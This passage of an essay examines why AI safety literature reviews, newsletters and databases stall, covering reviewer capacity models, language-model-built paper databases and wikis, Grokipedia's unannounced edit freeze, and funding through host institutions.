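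A scorecard project could do the same by publishing the evidence behind every grade and taking money from employees of several competing companies. If donors paid for several years in advance, the project would be safer still, because none of them could respond to a bad grade by refusing to renew.

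## A literature that grows faster than its reviewers

Funding can give a maintainer more hours to read, but the number of papers keeps growing too. Some projects may have stopped because their maintainers could no longer keep up with the field.

### How coverage falls

Suppose that a reviewer can handle m papers a week. New relevant papers arrive at a rate of a·e^(gt) a week, where a is the rate at the start, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years since the start. While no more than m papers arrive each week, the reviewer can cover them all. After that, the *coverage share*, the fraction of new relevant work that the project includes, is:

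(m/a)·e^(−gt)

The coverage share halves each time the literature doubles.

For example, a reviewer with 15 hours a week, about what Shah spent on an issue of his newsletter, can cover ten papers if each takes an hour and a half. That is enough if ten papers appear each week, but if 40 appear, the reviewer covers only a quarter of them and would need 60 hours to cover them all. A literature that grows by 20% a year doubles about every 3.8 years, so it would go from ten papers a week to 40 in between seven and eight years. After three years, the reviewer would already be covering only 58% of new papers.

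This is slightly too optimistic, because the reviewer also has to decide which papers to read. At Shah's speed of about five minutes a paper, screening 40 papers takes more than three hours, which leaves time to summarize only seven. At 180 papers a week, screening would take up all 15 hours.

A reviewer who falls behind can cover a narrower range of work or spend less time on each paper. Halving either one offsets one doubling of the literature. Sharing the work among several reviewers also helps, but they can keep up with growth only if their number grows too.

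### How fast the field is growing

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety* is a yearly survey that began in 2023. Its team estimates in *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, that the field is growing by around 20% a year, but doesn't explain where the number comes from. The survey has grown much faster, from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. If the field had grown by 20% in 2025, the same amount of searching would have found only about 360 links. The team attributes the increase both to growth in the field and to searching harder.

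| Count | Period | What it includes | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, main part | 2016–2020 | Traditionally formatted research from 17 organizations that work on safety | About 360 papers |
| Shallow review, 2023 | Recent work | Any line of research the team had heard of, if at least one person was recently working on it | About 200 links |
| Shallow review, 2024 | Mostly 2024 | Whatever seemed relevant to the team, including papers from searches of arXiv and conferences | About 300 links |
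| Shallow review, 2025 | December 2024 to November 2025 | Technical work from keyword searches, about 120 researchers' papers, forums, Twitter and other people's lists | About 800 links |

These counts follow different rules, so they can't be combined to show a trend. Only the database applied one rule to several years, and it did not show steady growth. Riedel and Deibel, who built it, found fewer technical safety papers from 2020 than from 2019. The drop affected many organizations, including the four largest contributors. The pandemic might have slowed research, or researchers might have switched to blog posts, which this part of the count excluded. Some organizations might not have known about their own newest papers yet. But the database's dating rule should have inflated the 2020 count, because a 2017 draft published in a journal in 2020 counted as a 2020 paper. Riedel and Deibel had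 no convincing explanation and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their data.

Mistakes can also make counts wrong. The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) left out relevant papers because of problems with its authors' code, and had to be corrected. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research checked one of the project's data files and reported that about half of that research was missing.

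Keyword searches miss papers whose authors use other words. The Shallow review team searched for "AI alignment" and also for "steerability", the term some academics prefer. Larks, who reviewed the field for donors, found a 2021 paper that did not contain the string "mesa", although its authors' blog post clearly presented it as work on "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Larks suspected that peer reviewers were the reason for the omission and thought it made the paper's significance much harder to understand.

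### Larks's reviews for donors

In his six yearly reviews, Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of a securities analyst. For each organization, he judged the year's research and compared it with the budget. He also estimated how long the organization's money would last, to gauge how urgently it needed more. In the 2018 edition he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody else had attempted this.

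He wanted someone who had paid no attention to the field all year to be able to make a well-informed donation after reading the review. At least some donors used it this way. One reader of the 2020 edition called it a great reference for quickly evaluating more organizations during a donation-matching drive.

The job involved much more than reading papers, and some organizations were hard to assess. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its results private and published almost nothing. Larks could see good reasons for secrecy but did not think donors should give money to people just because they claimed to be doing good work. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute could not share its finances with him because Oxford University had apparently banned it from fundraising.

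Larks organized the reviews by institution, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and CHAI. He focused on AI risk research, covered other risks only briefly, and set no fixed rule for which papers to include. CHAI and its associated academics produced so much that he covered only the pieces he found most interesting. He pointed out that he would have covered all the work of a small organization with a single report, but only a sample of CHAI's. A donor comparing their sections could therefore underestimate CHAI's output.

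The reviews were long. The 2020 edition discussed more than 20 works from the Future of Humanity Institute alone. In 2021 Larks advised against reading the review from start to finish and tagged each paper by subject so that readers could search for what they needed.

Larks also thought growth had made this kind of judgment more necessary. In 2018 he complained that the field's new respectability and funding had brought in a considerable amount of poor work, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics". People usually ignored such papers, but then every reader had to work out independently which ones to ignore, and Larks had seen people he respected take seriously work that he considered rubbish. If much of the growth consists of papers like these, readers lose less than it seems when reviews cover a smaller share of the literature, provided that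 someone they trust still does the screening.

Larks is not known to have given a reason for stopping. In the 2021 edition he apologized for cutting corners, which he blamed on his job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. But he had made the same apology in 2020 and still wrote the 2021 edition, so the apology doesn't show why he stopped.

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

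In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database meant to cover nearly all of a clearly defined part of the literature. Its main section contained roughly 360 papers. It also had about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and papers from organizations without a safety focus.

Riedel and Deibel found many of the papers in existing reviews and bibliographies, including lists on the safety organizations' own websites. Those lists were updated only occasionally and were hard for software to read, so they also emailed the organizations, and almost all of them replied. Riedel and Deibel asked organizations to publish their lists in a machine-readable format. Larks's reviews had prompted a similar change at AI Impacts, a research group that presented its work as a constantly updated wiki. Someone there told him that the group now had a separate page for its 2020 output and admitted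 that the wiki must have been annoying to review.

Classifying the papers took a lot of judgment. Riedel and Deibel went through more than 1,500 of them, excluded work aimed at the general public, and sorted the rest into technical research and "meta" research on subjects such as forecasting and governance. They tagged borderline papers so that someone could reconsider them later, and asked safety researchers to help with the ambiguous ones.

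They tried to collect citation counts automatically with a plugin that looked papers up on Google Scholar. The plugin sometimes matched the wrong paper, and it could make so many requests that Google Scholar blocked it. They had to enter some counts by hand.

The database's compilers chose not to search for every paper by every author at each organization. The search would have been laborious because researchers often moved between organizations, and most of it would have been redundant a year later, once the researchers had reported their papers to their employers. For a database like this, covering last year's papers is easier than covering last month's, so a slow update can take less work than a fast one and be more complete.

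Ozzie Gooen built AI Safety Papers, the search site for this database, in a few weeks for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. He wrote that Riedel and Deibel would probably update the database "every several months or so, depending on interest", and that he would try to update the site to match. The newest data then was from December 2020, and no later update is known.

One early user liked the site's speed and its summaries from the Alignment Newsletter but found little about their current topic. Another later asked for papers from the past couple of years to be added and offered to help find them. Gooen had expected to be busy with other things and had invited anyone to maintain or improve the site.

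The growth of the literature does not explain this lapse very well. If the database was never updated after its first release, its maintainers did not gradually fall behind. They worried about size and wrote that the database must not become unmanageable, but they thought a graduate student could maintain and expand it for a year as a side project. They also asked users to report even small benefits, such as finding one interesting paper, to help them decide whether more work was worthwhile. There is no record of whether they heard from enough people.

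### Covering fewer papers

Shah worried in 2019 that there would soon be too much alignment research for his newsletter to summarize. By 2021, researchers were producing more of it, and he was covering fewer papers at greater length.

Shah attributed this mostly to his opinions becoming firmer. When he wrote his first retrospective, he had been working in AI safety for a year and a half, and his views still seemed to change wildly every couple of months. They settled soon afterward, which gave him a clearer idea of what alignment researchers needed to know, and he began selecting papers partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of the subject. The growing literature made selection more necessary, but Shah did not describe the change as a way of coping with that growth.

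The newsletter covered a shrinking share of the field. It may still have covered nearly everything Shah considered important, but only he could tell. He warned that it had become a worse source for an overview of the field, though still a pretty good one. He wrote that other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set of papers, especially academic ones.

Readers of a selective digest can't tell why a paper is missing. Shah asked them not to treat his choices as an evaluation of people's work. A small advance on a well-known problem might be very important for the world and still not be worth telling other researchers about. He could also be wrong. When a paper didn't impress him and he then talked to its authors, his opinion of it almost always went up.

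### Spending less time on each item

The Shallow review team kept its coverage broad by accepting less depth. Gavin Leech, a founder of the research company Arb, ran the first three editions. Each edition sorts technical safety research into "agendas", groups of papers with similar methods or aims, and briefly describes each one, with links to recent work. The first edition included a warning that nobody, including its authors, had read all the material, and that the review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. Its introduction ended with "See you in 5 years", but the team published the next edition after one year.

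| Edition | Team | Time per entry | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leech and others | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| 2024 | Five named authors | About one hour | $8,000 from one grantmaker, then a private donor and Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | An Arb project; number not confirmed | About two hours | Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy); amount not confirmed |
| Next edition | "Stephen and the crew" | Not yet known | Leech, in full |

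McAleese and four others published the 2024 edition on 29 December 2024. Leech had asked for up to $17,600 on Manifund, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, one of the site's regrantors, gave the $8,000 minimum. Nanda thought such collections were valuable to newcomers, and Leech had convinced him that the previous edition got enough traffic to be worth updating. Leech later told donors on the project's Manifund page, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, to stop sending money because a private donor had offered to cover the rest. A useful overview can evidently attract money for another edition, at least when the edition costs this little.

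According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the team spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as the year before. For about 70 agendas, that is roughly 140 hours, or ten minutes for each of the 800 links. The real total was higher, because the team also collected more than 3,000 candidate links and sorted them, partly with software. They then sent the roughly 80-page draft to ten friends in the field and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

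The team spent ten minutes on each link, which was enough to tell readers that a paper exists and roughly what it is about, but not whether its argument works. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) did not assess quality and instead directed readers to one researcher's list of the year's best work. Donors who relied on Larks's judgments of quality would not find a replacement in this review. The 2023 edition said that, unlike Larks's reviews, it was not mainly meant to direct donations.

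The team relied on readers to find mistakes, and they found several. One researcher who had been in the 2023 edition noticed that he was missing from the next one, and the team restored his section. Another reader pointed out that a comment listed as a critique of one agenda was an attempt to summarize it. He had copied his complaint from the discussion of the 2023 edition, so the mistake had gone uncorrected for a year. In 2025 a group called AE Studio found that the titles listed for three of its outputs were invented, although the links were correct. Newcomers may need the survey most, but they probably can't spot mistakes like these.

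The review's wide range also makes it long, and one commenter thought the team should not publish it at all, because its length fools people into thinking that the field has made a lot of progress. The team thought the review was worth doing, but passed on the warning that "activity is not the same as progress".

In *Methodology* they predict that a list this detailed will eventually become impractical to compile by hand, even with help from language models. The series is continuing for now. In a comment on Manifund, apparently from 2026, Leech said he was fully funding a new edition, with none of the money going to him or his company. He thought plenty had happened during the year to justify it, and he expected the team to redo much of the classification by hand. The last two editions came out in December, so the next one is not late yet.

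### Dividing the field by subject

A third option is for each reviewer to cover one part of the field in depth. The 2025 review's sections on interpretability list about 200 outputs. At an hour and a half each, one person could cover them in about 300 hours a year, or six hours a week. Covering all 800 links in the review would take about 23 hours a week, even though the team had already screened out most of the candidates.

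Some of this division has already happened without anyone planning it. The 2024 review links to Nanda's annotated list of interpretability papers and to a reading list on evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do. The 2025 team also took links from four other people's regular lists, so part of the broad survey depends on narrower projects continuing.

The boundaries between subjects change, though. The Shallow review changed its main categories in 2025, and its reviewers expect to change them again. In 2024 much of the work they found most interesting was in "miscellaneous", which made them doubt their scheme. One new agenda in 2025, with 17 outputs already listed, was "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. If reviewers had divided up the subjects a year earlier, nobody would have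 been responsible for it.

Separate reviews also don't compare subjects with each other. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three areas where companies published few or no papers and had little incentive to publish more, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside funding. One was multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when many AI systems interact. An interpretability reviewer would have had no reason to notice that hardly anyone was working on multi-agent safety. To find gaps like this, someone has to read across the subjects. That person faces the original problem of keeping up with the literature, although good reviews of each subject would make the job much easier.

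### Whether a larger field supplies more reviewers

The coverage model assumes that capacity is fixed, but a growing field also contains more people who could review it. Suppose that there are N researchers who each write b papers a year, and that a fraction f of them also act as reviewers, each covering m papers a year. Together the reviewers cover f·N·m of the b·N new papers, assuming that no two of them cover the same one. The coverage share is then:

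f·m/b

The share of researchers needed as reviewers to cover every paper does not depend on the size of the field. If each researcher writes two papers a year (an invented number) and each reviewer covers 500, one researcher in 250 would have to be a reviewer. Growth reduces coverage only if reviewers become a smaller share of researchers or if each researcher writes more papers.

There is some evidence that the help available to reviewers grows with the field. Larks worked alone, while the 2024 Shallow review had five named authors and the 2025 team could ask 50 specialists for comments. A reader of the 2025 edition suggested recruiting the alumni of a research fellowship for future editions. In 2026, Leech said he was happy that other people had started mapping the field too, but he did not see their maps as replacements.

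But new researchers don't automatically become reviewers. In Larks's account of how the field might succeed, interesting problems attract new people, and solving them attracts more through credibility and prestige. People who join for those reasons will mostly want to solve problems themselves. They add to the literature immediately but may need years of experience before they can judge other people's papers well.

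More reviewers would not give readers more time, either. The 2025 Shallow review describes itself as still too long to read, even after all it leaves out. Even if a hundred reviewers each summarized their share of the literature perfectly, a reader with an hour a week would see only a small part of it, unless someone combined the summaries into something much shorter.

The admiring response to Larks's 2020 review argued that most people find it hard to ignore noise, so a fast-growing field will by default make deep work harder. A commenter was less worried. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, and she thought this was normal among people who wanted to think deeply.

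## Whether language models can take over the upkeep

One person would need 6,000 hours, or about three working years, to read 4,000 papers at an hour and a half each. By mid-April 2026, someone new to AI safety had used a language model to read and summarize nearly that many in about a month. If projects stop because their maintainers run out of time to read, language models could keep many of these projects going.

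Reading is only part of upkeep, though. Models can now find, sort and summarize papers cheaply. They can also rank papers, check claims and make corrections, but there is much less evidence that they do this reliably. Someone still has to keep the site running and answer for its mistakes.

| Step | What models can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new work | Search arXiv daily and follow citations | Noticing which sources the search misses |
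| Deciding what belongs | Apply a written rule to thousands of papers | Writing the rule and settling borderline cases |
| Summarizing | Condense an abstract or a whole paper | Making sure that important caveats survive |
| Judging importance | Produce scores and rankings | Deciding whether the rankings deserve any trust |
| Checking | Compare a claim with its source | Measuring how often the checks are wrong |
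| Correcting | Process a suggested edit in minutes | Settling disputes and keeping an honest record |
| Hosting | Write much of the site's code | Paying the bills and choosing to continue |
| Answering for errors | Draft a reply | Taking responsibility for the entry |

### A database that a newcomer built with Claude

The newcomer, a former quantitative trader, wanted to find datasets and earlier uses of particular techniques but knew of no good way to search for them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes the solution, which was to have Claude, Anthropic's language model, reduce each paper to a short entry. An AI system working on a specific problem could then go through all the entries and pick out the papers worth reading.

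The project started with about 350 papers from Claude's searches and existing lists. The newcomer then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database held close to 4,000 papers when the newcomer announced it, about ten times as many as the main part of the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database.

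Each entry includes a summary, tags, the authors and the year. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and the computing power they required, but the newcomer advised against relying heavily on the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 read about 30% of the papers. After realizing how many papers there would be, the newcomer switched to Sonnet 4.6 for the rest to save money. The announcement doesn't include a total cost or an error rate.

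Riedel and Deibel had no easy way to track researchers outside the safety organizations they contacted. Following citations can lead to anyone with a paper on arXiv, but it is a poor way to find blog posts. The newcomer also expected to have missed papers from 2020 and 2021, which had fewer earlier safety papers to cite.

Readers also found that the database had nothing from Distill and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic publish interpretability research. The person who suggested both sources had worked on that team. An experienced interpretability researcher would probably have spotted the omissions quickly, but a newcomer had little chance of noticing them.

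The newcomer found the database helpful for planning a project, but judged that most of the papers in it were not substantive. The database makes it much easier to find a paper on a given technique, but it is less useful for learning which ten papers mattered this year, the kind of judgment that Larks and Shah provided.

The newcomer planned to add forum and blog posts using code from the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection that people connected with Stampy had built. Although collection was automated, the dataset still depended on one maintainer, who told the newcomer that a public copy was out of date and that "I'm the main bottleneck" to fixing it. The maintainer wanted to finish two other pieces of work first and would not promise to return to the dataset afterward.

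On 6 September 2026, the announcement's text was the same as on 15 April and still described the forum and blog posts as work in progress. The newcomer may have added papers to the database since April without editing the announcement.

### Machine-run digests and wikis

*The Guardrail* is closer to the Alignment Newsletter. It collects new papers from arXiv every day. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then filters them for relevance to AI safety, sorts the relevant ones into ten areas and 52 narrower tags, and condenses each abstract into a sentence or two, which Shah would have called an advertisement. A weekly email ranks the top ten papers by significance and novelty.

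The Guardrail's maker says the model "isn't perfect, but it catches most things". Comparing its selections with an expert's independently compiled list would be one way to test this. The ranking is harder to test, because experts disagree about which papers are significant. If the model ranks papers from their abstracts, it also relies on how authors describe their own work.

Another site makes its classifications easier to check. It uses a language model to classify 2,328 safety papers from OpenReview, where machine learning conferences post submissions, and shows the model's reasoning for each one. Its makers have also published their prompts and code, so someone else could rerun the whole process.

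Language models write all of Longterm Wiki. Its creator estimated that a basic page costs about $3 to $6 to add and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. Regenerating a wiki of 500 basic pages four times a year would therefore cost $6,000 to $12,000 a year, while AISafety.info usually spent $12,000 a month. The wiki estimate leaves out the time people spend running the models and dealing with complaints.

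The wiki also uses models to check its facts, but their verdicts can mislead. Longterm Wiki's *QURI (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute)* names Ozzie Gooen as the founder of QURI, the institute that hosts the wiki. In May 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked this claim "confirmed" at 95%. But according to the model's note, the source describes Gooen founding Guesstimate, an earlier project, rather than QURI directly. The claim is probably true, but a reader who saw only the verdict would think the source stated it.

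QURI is winding down some of its work, according to its announcement *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. One reader offered to take over, but only if a return to grantmaking failed, and wanted to steer QURI toward ranking and clustering. Although the wiki's pages are cheap to produce, they will not stay current unless someone keeps running the models and paying for them.

### How often models get research wrong

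None of these alignment projects seems to have published a measured error rate, so the best evidence comes from other sciences. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that drew broader conclusions than the research supported, for example by turning "the treatment helped patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients".

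Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared directly with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization.

AI companies have since released stronger models than any in the study, so these rates should not be applied to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not have gone away by itself. It would matter in alignment research because many experiments there use small models or artificial setups, and a summary that leaves out those details can make a tentative result sound like a fact about all AI systems.

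A maintainer could estimate the error rate without rereading everything. Checking 100 random entries at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If five had serious errors, the rate across all 4,000 entries would probably be between 2% and 11%, or 80 to 440 entries. The maintainer could publish that range and repeat the test after changing models. The checkers would need to know the subject, though, and ten minutes might not be enough for a difficult paper.

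The people an entry describes can catch errors that other checkers miss. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) produces with its language model, Grok. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in his own 5,600-word entry, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He thought Grok had made up details from nothing in only seven of them. Another article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. His Wikipedia article had 700 words and no errors, but he thought it emphasized trivial events and lacked criticism of his work.

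We can't estimate an error rate for research summaries from one man's biography. But a search for invented facts would have missed most of the errors Adair found. It is also easy to mix up two people in a research database, where many authors share a name.

### How Grokipedia stopped without notice

Grokipedia launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. In the first few months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes. By February 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* reported that Grok was both proposing and approving most of the edits.

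Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits around 24 April 2026. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe noticing suggestions that had waited more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a simple update saying that SpaceX had gone public, but it got no decision either.

They then examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions from the previous three months. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting. To check whether Grok was changing articles without showing the changes in the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

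Spam does not seem to explain the halt, since nearly all the suggestions were factual updates and Grokipedia had been accepting about three-quarters of those. Grok's own edit requests had also stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which suggested to DiResta and Robertson that the halt began inside the company. They could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

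Thirteen people had submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions to Grokipedia, more than 40% of all those from humans, but they could not continue the work themselves because only Grok could change an article. Wikipedia's volunteers could carry on if a company stopped editing it. Grokipedia depended on one owner, however many people or copies of a model worked on it, so its truck factor was in practice one.

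Even the record of past corrections was unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site relabeled many accepted suggestions as rejected, although the articles still seemed to include some of them. Nine of the ten launch-week edits to one actress's page appeared as rejected after the change. A contributor who checked the log could have concluded that a successful correction had failed.

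The frozen pages also affected people who never visited the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a count of roughly 356,000 references to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If one of those systems relied on an outdated article, its users would have had little reason to suspect that updates to the article had stopped.

Edits to Grokipedia resumed in late September, about five months after they had stopped. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reported a new homepage and a new page of live edits, but the company did not immediately respond to questions. According to Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish news report, Grok had checked the Barack Obama article two days earlier but had last checked the sources for the Honolulu article about seven months earlier.

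The restart shows one advantage of automation. A person who returns to a digest after five months faces a daunting pile of unread papers, while the owner of an automated site can catch up by paying for more computing, though this still depends on the owner wanting to catch up.

### Whether summaries on demand make upkeep unnecessary

Perhaps nobody needs to maintain a shared reference. If a model can search the literature and write a good summary in a few minutes, readers can request one whenever they need it, and it won't matter that last year's database is out of date.

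People already use language models to write and organize wikis. Goedecke's *Endless AI-generated Wikipedia* describes a site where a model has written more than 62,000 pages, generating them as readers explore. Newton's *An LLM wiki changed how I work* describes a more selective method, which it credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy puts source documents in a folder and has a model organize them into a personal wiki, which it updates as he adds more. Newton, a technology journalist, has built one for the subjects he covers.

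Summaries that a language model writes on request would solve two problems that stopped earlier projects. Qiaochu Yuan found it hard to write for Arbital without knowing who the reader was, but a model can explain a topic such as logarithms separately to each reader. Readers would also be less able to rely on others to pay, because each would buy their own summary. At $3 each, 950 readers would spend $2,850, when one shared page might have served them all for $3. That is wasteful, but anyone who valued the summary at more than $3 would still have a reason to buy it.

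The argument holds only if readers know what to ask for. Someone looking for papers on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks, can ask for them. But much of a digest's value comes from papers its readers would never have looked for. They could ask a model for the month's most important work, but nobody has shown that models judge importance well in alignment research. Karpathy's method partly avoids this problem because he chooses the sources himself, which is easier for an expert than for a newcomer.

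It also assumes that future searches will still have good starting points. Claude's first 350 papers came partly from lists that other people had made. If those people stop making lists because everyone now asks a model, later searches may have less to build on, though models may also get better at searching without lists.

Trust is harder to establish when every reader gets a different summary. A specialist who corrects a private summary helps only one person, rather than everyone who would later read a shared page. Readers could check the original papers, but that uses up some of the time the summary was supposed to save. Because the Claude database was public, someone who knew the field looked at it, and the newcomer learned that Distill was missing.

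## Paid editors, host institutions and endowments

A correction to a public database helps everyone who uses it later, but someone has to make it. One way to keep a database corrected is to make upkeep part of someone's job. A *host institution* is a university, nonprofit, company or public body that employs a project's maintainers or runs its site. Zach Stein-Perlman was looking for a host institution on the day he launched AI Lab Watch.

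A project with a host institution can still stop. Rethink Priorities supported the weekly summaries of forum posts, which paused after about eight months. Ten alignment projects are too few to show how much a host usually helps, but biologists have kept public databases long enough to give a better idea.

### Which biological databases survived

Attwood and colleagues (2015) looked at what had happened to 326 biological databases over 18 years. More than 60% were dead, and another 14% were archives that nobody updated any more, which left fewer than 85 still current.

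If a constant fraction q of the remaining databases lapses each year, the share still current after n years is (1 − q)^n. For 26% to remain after 18 years, q has to be about 7%, so half have lapsed after a little over nine years. The real rate probably varied from year to year. Nobody can calculate the same rate for alignment projects, because nobody has a full list of the ones that started.

Most of the surviving databases were important to their institution's main focus and had core institutional support. This doesn't prove that the support saved them, since institutions may choose to support databases that are already good and widely used. But it suggests that a host offers weak protection when the project is a sideline, as summarizing forum posts was for Rethink Priorities.

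Long-lived databases in molecular biology also tend to have more than one funder. Governments are their most common funders and universities their most common hosts. Even a famous database can struggle for money. OMIM, a roughly 50-year-old catalog of human genes and genetic disorders, asks its users for donations.

Medicine has something closer to a research digest, the *living review*, which its authors commit to updating as new work appears. Many living reviews begun early in the Covid-19 pandemic seem never to have been updated, so the commitment alone does not keep a review current.

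### Checking every list on a schedule

The nonprofit Alignment Ecosystem Development runs AISafety.com, a different site from AISafety.info, which lists courses, funders, local groups and other resources for people entering the field. The team used to make most corrections when it happened to learn of changes. It has since scheduled thorough reviews of the whole database behind each list, and it still makes other corrections immediately.

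Sweeps help find changes that are otherwise easy to miss. A new funder will publicize itself because it wants applicants, but a local group that stops meeting usually tells nobody outside the group.

Suppose a fraction r of a list's entries goes out of date each year, and the team checks the whole list every T years. Just before a check, about rT of the entries are wrong, and the average over time is about rT/2. If 20% of entries go out of date each year (an invented figure), checking every six months keeps the average at about 5%, and checking yearly keeps it at about 10%. With no checks, almost half of the entries would be wrong after three years.

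A timetable for checking entries helps keep them from going out of date unnoticed. It also makes a departing maintainer easier to replace, because the next person can see what needs checking and when. But it doesn't bring in money, and this team has depended on short grants. It works well for tasks any careful person can do, such as checking whether a course is still running, but it doesn't help a newcomer decide which of this month's papers matter.

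### Paying one person to edit a wiki

A grant paid Pablo Stafforini to edit the Effective Altruism Wiki, which is part of the Effective Altruism Forum. Forum users could also edit the pages as volunteers. A paid editor can write the dull but necessary pages that volunteers avoid and keep the style and categories consistent.

But if one editor does most of the work, the wiki's truck factor is still one, and with a short grant, funding may also stop when the grant ends. Volunteers can still correct pages after the editor leaves, which a newsletter's readers can't do. They probably would not write many new pages, given how few people wrote for Arbital.

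Nuño Sempere published an external evaluation of the wiki in December 2021. Such an evaluation can help a funder decide whether to renew a grant, because the maintainer is not a neutral judge of the wiki's benefits. But it takes time, which is hard to justify when the grant is small.

Some LessWrong users have discussed paying part-time staff to curate an alignment newsletter. One thought the job would not take someone as skilled as Shah. Another replied that summarizing well is very hard, and that having interesting opinions about the papers is even harder. An editor less skilled than Shah could probably write a wiki page on an established idea by drawing on existing explanations. A digest of new papers is harder, because the editor may be the first person outside the research team to explain the result.

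### A database at a university

The MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in August 2024, collects AI risks from published "frameworks", which are lists or classifications of such risks. Its team extracts each risk and sorts it by cause and subject.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
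| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

In *Repository Updates* (2024), the notice for Version 2, the MIT AI Risk Repository team committed to maintaining the database through 2025 and said it intended to share an update every quarter. The team released two versions in 2025, eight months apart. The content was also somewhat delayed, since five of the nine frameworks in Version 4 dated from 2023 or 2024.

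The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced Version 4, gives the database's size as more than 1,700 risks in its opening, but as more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks further down. Adding up the versions gives 74 frameworks, and 65 is the total after Version 3, so the team probably reused an old description. The mistake is trivial, but it shows how easily part of a page can go out of date even while people are working on it.

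Anyone can suggest a framework. At least one reviewer checks it against written criteria, and the team publishes a record of what it included and excluded. Since Version 2, one author has done the extraction and sorting for each update, taking unclear cases to the rest of the core team, so the university's name doesn't necessarily mean that many people do the work. The written rules matter more for continuity, because a new researcher could learn them from the public spreadsheet and the team's paper, but couldn't have learned Shah's judgment that way.

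The project also depends on its host, and even a famous university may not keep a group going, as the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shows. MIT's repository may last much longer, but its two-year record is too short to tell.

### A report that governments asked for

Governments can give a review a budget and a deadline. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, they backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The UK government published an interim edition in May 2024 under the report's original title, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the interim edition covered AI capabilities, AI risks and ways to reduce those risks. It grouped the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

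The first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and the second followed in February 2026. The UK government provides the secretariat that coordinates the expert writers, and countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel. If Bengio or one of the writers left, the governments behind the report could find a replacement, but no reader of Larks's reviews was able to find someone else to write them.

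Each edition came out shortly before an international summit on AI. A summit gives the writers a firm deadline and an audience, but it also ties the report to a diplomatic process that could end or move on to other subjects. The secretariat could lose its funding after an election for reasons unrelated to the report's quality.

The report also doesn't replace the lapsed alignment digests. Its main readers are policymakers, and it covers all of general-purpose AI, so only part of it is about alignment research.

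### A journal that pays its reviewers

Jess Riedel, who helped build the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, is now trying a more institutional approach as a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, alongside Dan MacKinlay. The journal began with eight senior editors, seven advisors, a software lead and a head of operations. The senior editors decide which papers to accept and who joins or leaves their board. The managing editors run operations and strategy, and they intend to pass that work to staff and eventually to an editor-in-chief, whereas few of the lapsed projects planned how to replace their founders.

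The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence is the journal's fiscal sponsor, and the founders expect to set up an independent nonprofit.

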